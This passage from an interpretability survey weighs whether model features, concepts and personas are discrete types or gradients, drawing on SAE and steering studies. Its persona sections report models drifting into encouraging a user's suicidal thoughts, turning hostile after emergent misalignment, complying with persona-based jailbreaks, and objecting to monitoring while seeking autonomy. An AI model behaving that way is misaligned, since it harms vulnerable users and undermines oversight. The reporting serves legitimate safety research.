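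Here $\hat h_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $\mathcal M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct every activation on their own. If one of them fails to activate on an input where it should, the error at the smallest size increases, even if a later feature compensates at larger sizes.

The table compares this SAE with a standard one that had the same dictionary size and averaged 40 active features per token.

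| | Standard | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training the nested SAE with five dictionary sizes took about 50% longer than training a standard SAE. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the nested SAE's directions, compared with 55% for the standard SAE, so the nested features shared fewer parts.

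Nested training has its own problems. *Feature Hedging* (2025) points out that the inner levels are in effect small SAEs, which tend to mix correlated features, and that nesting therefore reduces absorption but increases mixing. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that a theoretical argument for nesting needs an extra assumption to ensure that the smallest level learns the general feature.

Nested SAEs show that much of the splitting and absorption in standard SAEs comes from the training objective. This doesn't establish that the hierarchy they produce is real, because their own objective rewards broad features followed by narrow ones. Cutting the evenly spread line into two slices, then cutting each slice in two, would produce a perfect tree even though the line contains no types. Bussmann and colleagues recovered a known tree from artificial data but did not run the matching control on a continuous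 gradient.

### General features in very large dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that standard SAEs can recover both general and specific features if they are large enough and allow enough active features. They assume that a model builds its representations from a finite set of basic features, and prove that larger dictionaries then recover more of them, starting with the most common. Their proof that the set is unique also assumes that the features' strengths vary freely. For example, nine coloured shapes can replace three colours and three shapes if the strengths are fixed, but if blueness and squareness vary independently, no finite list of combinations can reproduce every mixture using one active feature at a time.

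Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Comparing features only by direction can miss slicing. Suppose a small SAE covers the circle with three directions and a larger one covers it with eight, spaced 45 degrees apart. Each of the three is within 22.5 degrees of one of the eight, a cosine of at least 0.92, so all three count as persisting even though narrower slices have replaced them. Comparing when the features fire is a better test. If each point on the circle uses its two nearest directions, the activations of a broad feature and its narrow replacement have a correlation of at most 0.55. Peng and colleagues also ran this stricter test with a threshold of 0.7, and 60% of the features persisted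 in one model and 66% in the other. By contrast, k-means clusters of the same data only became smaller as their number grew.

Some general features disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. With 512 features, one caught at least 88% of the inputs beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the closest equivalent still caught all of the "ah" inputs but only 24% to 39% of the other three groups, which had gained features of their own. With 131,072, a general feature again caught at least 93% of each group, alongside the specific ones.

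However, the largest SAE used 128 active features per text and the smaller ones used 32. When the team allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so the limit on active features probably caused it. A similar limit may partly explain the combinations that Leask and colleagues found in SAEs with about 40 active features per token.

The team also tested three hierarchies with known labels: first letters, places and biological species. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features recovered every level best. This is the strongest evidence so far that splitting can follow a real hierarchy, but it comes from embeddings of whole texts, and the labels were already discrete. A general feature that persists at every dictionary size could still be a gradient, such as how formal a text is.

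## Continuous concepts split into separate features

Temperature, age and the formality of a text vary by degree. If the features for such a concept look sharply separate, either the language model or the SAE must have introduced the divisions. Researchers can check which by writing inputs across the whole range and seeing where the activations fall. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, did this with Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and then examined how five kinds of SAE represented the same concepts.

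### Smooth curves in activations

Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as the temperature outside (150 versions), a person's age (99) or the year (199). They did the same with days of the week at different times, and with about 900 colour codes. They recorded the last token's activation at layer 19 of 32 for each sentence and plotted the activations along their main directions of variation. Temperatures and ages fell in order along a line, years along a helix and days around a circle. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface on which hue and lightness varied smoothly.

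Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold. Strictly, a one-dimensional manifold looks like an unbroken line up close, so seven separate points on a circle would not qualify. Bhalla and colleagues concede that their use of the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and leave open whether real activations meet the definition. Finding that activations lie in few dimensions does not settle this, because gut communities also lie in few dimensions.

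To test whether the model uses these curves, the team steered it by changing an activation partway through the computation and watching the output. They averaged the activations in each part of a range, then moved one prompt's activation through five to ten evenly spaced points between neighbouring averages. For temperature, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly.

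In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered the same model through weekdays, months, letters and ages. When they followed a curve fitted through the average activations, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but when they steered in a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that following the curve had a similar advantage for a purely numerical quantity, the mean of a distribution that a model was estimating.

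These experiments show that the order of values along the curve affects the output, but smooth output is weak evidence that the representation is continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged over 16 prompts, and the average of many abrupt switches at slightly different points is smooth. They also steered at layer 28, close to the output, which leaves the model little computation to turn a gradual change into a sudden one.

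The way Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text is better evidence for a gradient. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) gave the model text with a fixed line width, where predicting the next line break requires counting the characters since the last one. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Classifiers trained to read the count from an activation were typically off by about five characters, so activations for neighbouring counts, such as 41 and 42, must overlap heavily, with no gap between them. When the team replaced the activation's position on the curve with that of another count, the model's prediction of whether to break the line changed.

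The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used splits this continuous curve into ten overlapping features. One fires between roughly 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and at most character counts two features are active. The same features recur in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting, so finding a feature at several sizes cannot show that it is a type.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

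The weekday circle is the best-known example of a manifold in a language model, though it may not actually be a manifold. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) by grouping SAE features that pointed in similar directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this produced circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. They then gave two larger models problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. Moving the starting day to a new position on the circle changed the answer, and in early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

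Engels and colleagues noticed that the days of the week sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. But when they added "very early" or "very late" to a day, its activation moved slightly towards the previous or next day. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that interpretation without using an SAE. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved around it in equal steps. At layer 2, these steps hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. At layer 28 the change was smooth, which would explain the earlier steering result. A tiny movement along the curve at layer 2 also affected a late layer 3.7 times as strongly between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral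 7B and only 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL.

Steps of this kind are common in language models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line between the activations of two unrelated prompts. The output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and was almost absent in models with random weights. But later layers could produce such a step from a continuous gradient in earlier ones, much as a thermostat switches abruptly while temperature changes continuously, so a step in the output does not require separate states in the activations.

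Gupta and colleagues therefore also looked for inputs that would fill the arcs between days. They found none:

- *Time of day.* Changing the hour in a sentence moved the activation almost entirely out of the plane of the circle. The shift within the plane was at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute. An equally large move in the direction that separates late from early changed it by one to two hours.
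- *Uncertainty.* Sentences that left open which of two days was meant moved activations towards the centre of the circle, along the line from one of the days, and not around the circle towards the other.
- *Ordinary text.* In 32,799 excerpts from the web that ended in a weekday, the days at first looked smeared together. The team then swapped in the other six days and subtracted the average of all seven versions, which removed any effect of the context that was common to every day. Seven clear clusters remained.

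The correction in the last test cut the typical scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the circle, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. If the scatter is round and bell-shaped, neighbouring days were 1.96 standard deviations apart before the correction and 5.5 after it. At 1.96, two equal bell curves still form a single peak, so the raw data would have shown no gap between types that are well separated. Context hides the gap much as differences between laboratories can hide one in pooled gut data.

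Weekdays are types if the test is whether the space between clusters is empty. They are also about as easy a case as language offers, because there are seven words for them and none for a day between Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can represent a manifold in more than one way. Bhalla and colleagues call the tidiest way subspace capture. A small, fixed group of features fires on every input from the manifold, and only the strengths of the features tell one position from another. Formally, an SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal M$ with precision $\varepsilon$ if some group $S^*$ of at most $k_{\mathcal M}$ features satisfies

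$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S^*}z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal M,$$

where $D_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i(x)$ its strength. The limit $k_{\mathcal M}$ is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the manifold. For a circle this is two, although a single angle gives the position.

Alternatively, features can tile the manifold, each covering a different stretch. If these stretches hardly overlap, the manifold is shattered. In dilution, which lies between capture and shattering, several features fire together at each point, the active group changes gradually along the curve, and the total number of features is far larger than $k_{\mathcal M}$.

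The definition of capture allows only two directions for a circle, but an SAE needs at least three to represent a circle around the origin, because its feature strengths cannot be negative. A real SAE could therefore have features that span exactly the right plane and still fail the definition. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from accurate reconstruction when the dictionary contains suitable directions that overlap little with one another, but their proof uses an idealised decoder that allows negative strengths.

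They tested the scheme on artificial data with known structure. It contained 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, placed at random in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of one position on each of four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once, and measured how well each shape could be rebuilt from only as many features as it has dimensions.

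Capture was best when about four features were active. With fewer, single features covered several unrelated shapes, and with more, many redundant features covered the same shape. A second measure, based on which features are active together, gave the cleanest groups at 8 to 16 active features. That range fits the geometry better, since four random shapes have about ten dimensions in total. By either measure, the best setting depends on how many concepts a typical activation contains and how many dimensions each one takes up, and both numbers are unknown for a language model.

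The team then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's activations, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. Reconstruction of each manifold kept improving even when the number of features allowed was well above the manifold's number of dimensions, then levelled off. The team interpreted this as dilution. The result is an average over manifolds and designs, so some individual cases may be closer to capture or to shattering.

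Plots of single features show that some year features fire once every ten years, according to the last digit, while others encode the decade. The last-digit features probably arise because Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", and the team recorded activations at the last token. The activations may therefore combine a discrete signal for the last digit with a gradual change from year to year. The weekday features each favoured one day, as expected if the days are seven separate states.

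Individual features differed greatly between SAEs, but for inputs from a single manifold, the SAEs represented positions on it in much the same way. Manifolds may therefore explain part of the instability between random seeds.

### Regrouping the pieces

If an SAE spreads a concept over many features, an analyst has to work out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their directions, but features for distant stretches of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which features fire together and which exclude one another. They set $s_i$ to 1 when feature $i$ is active and to −1 when it is not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets:

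$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$ after accounting for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other. An algorithm then groups features that have strong couplings, whether positive or negative. Negative couplings matter because exclusion can also be a clue that two features belong to the same concept, as with features for freezing and hot weather, which never fire together.

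| | Features in the group | Active on one input | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about as many as dimensions | all of them | positive |
| Shattering | many more | one or a few | negative |
| Dilution | many more | overlapping subsets | mixed |

The method recovered the shapes in the artificial data. In Llama, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and an unexpected group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The comparison with other methods used only three features for each of three manifolds. The Ising model's couplings separated the three groups, while similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, the chance that one feature fires given that another does, worked about as well as the Ising model. Bhalla and colleagues describe all such regrouping as a workaround until someone designs a tool that looks for manifolds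 directly.

A recovered group may instead be a set of separate types. The team summarise a group $G$ by the average sign of its couplings, $\rho(G)$. Suppose ten features tile a curve, with neighbours firing together and all other pairs excluding each other. Nine of the 45 pairs are positive and 36 are negative, so $\rho=-0.6$. For ten types that never occur together, $\rho=-1$. With a threshold of 0.5, both groups count as shattered. The pattern of the couplings distinguishes the two cases better than their average does, because positive couplings link the features on a gradient into a chain, while separate types have no positive couplings.

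### Why training rewards tiling

SAEs can lower their loss by tiling a manifold with many features, even when a few would be enough. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points spread around a circle of radius 1. The feature directions spread out around the circle. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each feature fired on a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly each time.

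The saving comes from the penalty on total strength. If $n$ evenly spaced directions rebuild every point exactly, using the two nearest, the average total strength is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

This gives 1.27 for 4 features, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, and it can never fall below 1. Going from 4 to 8 features cuts the penalty by 17%, but going from 8 to 24 cuts it by less than 5%, so extra features soon help little on a circle. The gains lasted much longer on hollow spheres in more dimensions, and for some spheres the loss levelled off only after at least 10,000 features.

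A dictionary has a fixed size, so features spent on a common manifold are not available for rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They assumed that the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it receives $n$ features. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

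$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were discrete. An SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts, because most of the other features went to the manifold.

They could not determine whether this happens in real SAEs. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing rates of features in the Gemma Scope SAEs. But those rates fell with an exponent of 0.57 to 0.74, and in their formula that exponent is $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and crowding out would not occur. The rates are also unreliable evidence about $\alpha$ because tiling changes how often features fire.

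In another of their experiments, which gives the best evidence against crowding out, the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, and the SAEs stopped at about two features per dimension. This may be the more realistic case, since concepts in language models do vary in intensity. The SAEs probably stopped there because they switch a feature on at a fixed threshold. Such a feature covers a wide arc when the concept is strong and a narrow arc when it is weak, so it is poorly suited to tiling. TopK SAEs choose features by rank, so the result may not hold for them. In Gemma Scope, Michaud and colleagues found few features whose directions almost coincided. This is evidence against very fine tiling, but not against coarse tiling, such as ten features covering a long curve.

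### Two-state features in a model of 3D shapes

Position in space is continuous, but Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Features Emerge as Discrete States* that a network represents it in discrete states. They studied Dora-VAE, which compresses a three-dimensional object into 4,096 vectors, each tied to a point on the object, and then rebuilds the object from them. They trained an SAE with 512 features on vectors from 53,000 objects, with about eight features active per vector. Although three numbers are enough to give a point's position, most features were active only within a certain band along one axis.

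The team then weakened features step by step and measured the error in the rebuilt object, repeating this 848,000 times. The error typically changed little at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. The rise was more abrupt for features with a larger effect. Parts of an object also appeared in a new place without sliding there. Miao and colleagues concluded from this that a feature tends towards one of two states, present or absent.

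The stripes could easily come from the SAE, since the character-count features also each fire on one stretch of a continuous curve. Another of the team's results supports this explanation. When they trained SAEs on different parts of the data, the average similarity of matched features fell from 0.42 with 256 features to 0.21 with 1,024. They suspect the similarity fell because position can be tiled in many ways. If the stripes belonged to the network itself, different SAEs should have found the same ones.

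The removal experiment is harder to dismiss, because the abrupt change occurs in the network's own output. However, weakening a feature is not the same as moving along the gradient. If a point on a circle lies exactly in the direction of one feature, weakening that feature moves the point towards the centre without changing its angle. Even a network that computes position continuously from the angle would therefore leave the shape in place until the signal became too weak, and the shape would then vanish without sliding. To test for separate states, the team would have to move a vector through the activations of neighbouring positions, as Gupta and colleagues did with weekdays.

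Miao and colleagues argue that one of their findings, how far a feature must fade before the error jumps, is not an artefact of the SAE. Neither the feature's strength nor its frequency explained much of this distance. However, that result doesn't show where the bands come from. Their explanation for the bands is that training adjusts a feature's direction most at the positions where the feature is already strong, which would gradually confine it to one region. They have not yet tested this on simpler networks.

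The weekday study found separate states without an SAE, but in a concept that consists of only seven words. The shape study examined a continuous quantity, but used an SAE to divide it before looking for divisions. Neither study shows a network splitting a gradient into types by itself. Repeating the weekday tests on temperature or colour would be a much better check, because those concepts have intermediate values that can be used as inputs.

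## Personas in activation space

Language models can answer questions as different characters, such as a helpful assistant, a pirate or a ghost, which researchers call personas. If personas are types, a model should usually be in one of a few separate states, whereas if they are positions on shared axes, such as earnest to theatrical, it could be anywhere between two characters. Developers train most chat models to act as one persona, the Assistant, so much of the research measures how far a model has moved from it.

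### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the personas of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, including "gamer", "oracle" and "hive". For each role, they paired each of five instructions to play it with each of 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

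A third model classified each response as fully in role, somewhat in role (still identifying as an AI) or not in role. The team discarded the last group and kept the other two separate. They averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in a group's responses to get a role vector. A role could have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", so each model had between 377 and 463.

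Principal component analysis (PCA) showed that the role vectors vary mainly along a few directions. It took four components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The roles' positions on it were similar across models, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair. On the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of the others.

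The team also recorded responses from each model acting as its normal self. On a scale from 0 to 1 that covers all the role vectors, this default Assistant lay only 0.03 from the end of the first component. On the next nine components it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis, which points from the average of the $R$ fully in-role vectors to the default Assistant:

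$$v=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r .$$

At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. A similar first component appeared when the team replaced the roles with 240 traits, such as "calm" and "flippant", so the axis is not just a product of the list of roles.

### Averages, lists and labels

None of this shows whether personas are types, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their main analysis does not test for clusters among the role vectors, and it uses clustering only on users' messages, with k-means. PCA cannot replace such a test, because it finds axes whether or not clusters exist. For example, two equal groups at −1 and 1 have a variance of 1, and so do points spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73.

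The density of the map also depends on the list of roles. The list includes near synonyms, such as "evaluator", "examiner" and "reviewer", which will form a dense patch in any model that represents their meanings. A gap between two characters may exist only because the list has no role between them, just as small samples left gaps in the gut data.

Averaging hides the spread within each role. Suppose the responses for two roles differ on average by half a standard deviation along some axis. The best boundary between them would still put about 40% of the responses on the wrong side. But with 1,200 responses per role, the two averages would be about 12 standard errors apart, and a plot of role vectors would show two distinct points.

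Individual responses do overlap. When Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 responses onto the Assistant Axis, the average default response fell at about the 25th percentile. Default responses were a tiny share of the data, yet at least a quarter of all responses were more Assistant-like than that average, whichever end the percentiles start from. In some of these, the model probably ignored its instructions and stayed the Assistant, so the overlap does not rule out a gap. But it does show that the Assistant's place at the edge of the role averages is a poor guide to where single responses fall.

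Averaging can also make types look like a gradient. If a model had only two states, Assistant and non-Assistant, and each role triggered them in a different proportion, the role vectors would still spread out along a line. Separating full from partial role-play reduces this problem but can create a false gap. If the degree of role-play ran evenly from 0 to 1 and the judge's cutoff were 0.5, a role's two vectors would lie at 0.25 and 0.75. At least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen have two vectors, so an apparent gap in the map could come from the judge's categories.

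### Steering and drift

Lu and colleagues next steered the models along the axis by adding a multiple of it to the activations at every token. They told each model to play one of 50 roles close to the Assistant, then asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen in the role of a debugger answered with its real name and developer. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they steered it further, it answered as C-17 and wrote that it prayed to the god of the code.

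When steered, Qwen usually invented a human life, Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. The share of responses with a new persona rose as the steering grew stronger, which suggests gradual movement. But each share is an average over 1,000 combinations of instruction and question, which could hide sudden switches, as in the weekday steering.

Models also move along the axis without steering. The team simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. The target models stayed close to the Assistant when discussing code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. These trajectories are averages too, so they could hide jumps in single conversations.

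Single conversations are therefore better evidence of gradual movement, and Lu and colleagues describe several. In one, Llama's projection on the axis fell slowly as a simulated user in distress grew attached to the model, which eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The latest user message also explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position on the axis. This looks more like a position that follows the conversation than a state that resists change, although each message also depends on what came before it.

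Distance from the Assistant predicts harmful behaviour only moderately. Qwen played a role for one turn and then received a harmful request. The further its first response was from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. However, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon complied more often, so describing a persona takes more than one axis.

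To keep models near the Assistant, the team capped their movement. If $v$ now has length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed, the activation becomes

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0\big).$$

The cap raises an activation's projection onto the axis to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on standard tests. The axis therefore affects behaviour, but $\tau$ isn't a natural boundary. The team chose it by trying four percentiles of the projections and keeping the one with the best balance between safety and capability.

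### Curved maps of persona space

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) treated personas as points on a curved, continuous surface. They used about 2,000 descriptions, including 500 of literary characters, and recorded activations from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated that the surface has 15 to 23 dimensions.

They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured distance along the links instead of in a straight line. To test this measure, they took a persona, a second that behaved much like it and a third that behaved very differently, and checked which of the two was closer to the first. In Llama, the similar persona was closer 62% of the time by straight-line distance and 68% of the time along the links, compared with 50% by chance. The improvement supports a curved surface over a flat one, but it doesn't help decide between a surface and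 separate types, because a network of nearest neighbours can also join clusters across a gap.

Professional roles formed dense clusters, while fictional characters were more isolated. Xu and colleagues showed that the difference in curvature remained when they compared regions of similar density. The professional clusters may still be dense because the collection of personas covers many professions. Steering along the surface also gave more coherent intermediate personas than steering in a straight line. This is only weak evidence against a gap between personas, since the route runs through other known personas.

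Smaller studies are consistent with shared axes. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports that eight vectors for styles of reasoning spanned an effective 1.85 to 3.74 dimensions, depending on the model, so the eight "reasoning personas" are largely mixtures of the same few directions. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) shows activations for four topics forming distinct clusters, but its plot uses linear discriminant analysis, which, like the method behind the 2011 enterotype plot, favours separation between labelled groups. Some clusters still overlapped, which the paper interprets as a sign of a continuous space.

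Clusters can also be useful without being types. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured how Gemma 3 27B ranked 500 tasks under 15 persona prompts and with no persona prompt. The researchers clustered the results and picked one persona from each cluster to get a varied set. This method would work equally well if the personas lay on a gradient.

### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

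The best case for discrete personas comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the evidence as part of a philosophical argument about which parts of a language model might count as minds. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then expressed hostility to humans and recommended violence when asked about unrelated topics, while models fine-tuned on secure code did not.

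Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing a misaligned model's features with those of the original. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the main difference was a feature for a toxic persona. Adding this feature's direction to the activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. Chen and colleagues (2025) started from named traits instead. They prompted models to show a trait and then to suppress it, and used the difference in activations as a persona vector. Their vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's personality.

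Both methods produce a direction, and a model can lie at any point along a direction. Chen's method would return a vector whether evil was a type or a matter of degree, because even points spread evenly along a line have different averages in each half. Wang's feature came from a sparse autoencoder, so it would also have to reappear when the autoencoder was trained with other random seeds. Beckmann and Butlin add that Chen's vectors shift together during fine-tuning and that Wang's are not at right angles to one another. These findings again suggest shared axes.

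The coherence of the misaligned character is harder to dismiss. In a related experiment, a model was fine-tuned to delete files and then named Hitler as an ideal dinner guest. Examples of file deletion cannot have taught it that, so it must have linked the two behaviours before fine-tuning. A type would explain the link, but so would an axis along which many kinds of bad behaviour increase together. If the character is a type, though, models should rarely stop partway between it and their usual character.

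Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that different kinds of narrow training converge. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on extreme sports moved in highly correlated directions, which Beckmann and Butlin interpret as reaching the same region. But two models can move in the same direction and stop at different distances. A stronger test would be to fine-tune many models by different amounts and check whether they cluster around one distance.

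### Regions that hold a model

Beckmann and Butlin organise the literature around three hypotheses:

- *Gateway features.* A single persona vector affects behaviour in most or all contexts.
- *Persona space.* Persona vectors combine into a space with few dimensions, and a model's position in it sets its general character.
- *Persona regions.* The space contains stable regions with natural boundaries, each corresponding to a coherent persona.

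Beckmann and Butlin consider the first well supported and the second promising but limited. Only the third makes personas types, and they say that a space with few dimensions does not establish it. They call a region a basin of attraction if models tend to enter it and are hard to move out of it. They propose three such basins: the Assistant, the evil persona and "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious.

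Resistance to leaving is weaker evidence for types than it seems. Let $x_t$ be a model's position on an axis at turn $t$ and $m_t$ the position towards which the user's message pulls it, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1}=0.8\,x_t+0.2\,m_t .$$

If the pull changes from 0 to 1, the model covers only about half the distance in three turns, and it is just as slow to return. Yet for every constant pull $m$ it eventually settles at $x=m$, so the points where it can settle form a continuum. Separate basins would have a stronger effect than this slowness, because the same messages would leave the model in different places depending on where it started.

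The evidence for the Assistant basin is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a model leaves it only under pressure from the conversation, but Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models to it "only loosely". In one of their conversations, Qwen began in the persona of a broker of insider information, then moved back towards the Assistant as the user asked for ordinary explanations. Given a harmful request at that point, it refused in half of the repeated runs. This even split could reflect a single intermediate state or a mixture of two states.

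The evil persona has better evidence, because Beckmann and Butlin report a study in which models that had entered it during a conversation were difficult to steer back. This could be the dependence on starting point that one would expect from a basin. However, the conversation by then contains the model's own bad answers, which may prompt more bad answers. The evidence for Aura includes a conversation in which Qwen drifted steadily away from the Assistant, as one would expect on a gradient. Researchers in another study fine-tuned a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious. The model then also objected to monitoring and said it wanted autonomy, but a shared axis could also explain why these attitudes appeared together.

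Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona persists by editing the KV cache, the record of earlier tokens that a model uses as it generates text. They prepared an Aura conversation with Qwen and shifted the stored values for the model's own tokens towards the Assistant by about 15%. When each version was asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (fully Assistant) to 9 (fully Aura).

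The edit shows that a persona persists partly because the model draws on its own earlier activations. The model's answers changed completely, but two settings can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. A series of edits between 0% and 15% could show this. The individual scores would also help, since an average of 2.1 can come from mildly Aura-like answers or from a mixture of 0s and 9s.

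According to Beckmann and Butlin, a persona is deeper than a role. An Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model with a deeply induced Voldemort character doesn't. They also cite a study in which historical roles left a model's representation of what is true largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changed it more broadly. If they are right, a map of 275 prompted roles may mostly describe surface variation within one persona, and it could not show how many personas there are, no matter how evenly the roles are spread. But these studies compare light prompting with heavier training, and models with intermediate amounts of training might fill the gap between them.

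### Narrow effects of character training

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the Assistant were a single unit, training that changed its character should change its behaviour everywhere. The finding therefore suggests that what looks like one character is partly a collection of habits tied to particular situations. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, narrow training has broad effects.

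However, some character training does generalise. On its alignment science blog, Anthropic reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour on very different tests. Explaining why some actions are better and describing Claude's character more fully worked better than demonstrations of good behaviour, which were often not enough. Because the training method affects how broadly behaviour changes, a broad change is poor evidence that the Assistant is a type. It could also come from movement along a shared axis.

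### Archetypes found in text

Some researchers claim a definite number of personas. Shigemura (2025), in *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation*, gave a language model strings of random characters, asked it to introduce itself and fed its answers back to it, for 152 cycles in total. Shigemura reports three stable modes in the abstract and four archetypes in an appendix. These were identified from measures of the text, such as rhythm and punctuation, so they are not clusters of activations.

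The procedure may have created some of this structure. Answers that resembled the starting pattern had more influence on later cycles, which built in some persistence. Three of the archetypes (Observer, Resonator and Constructor) also have names that match the stages of the feedback loop (Observation, Resonance and Construction).

Shigemura reports significant differences between the modes ($p<0.01$), but groups made by cutting up a gradient would also pass such a test. The F statistic, which compares the means of several groups, has the same formula as the Calinski-Harabasz index. For 152 points spread evenly along a line and cut into three equal groups, the F statistic is $(3+1)(152-3)=596$, and any value above 5 is significant at that level. Evidence for types would require the same number of archetypes to appear with other models and other text measures, and few answers to lie between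 them.

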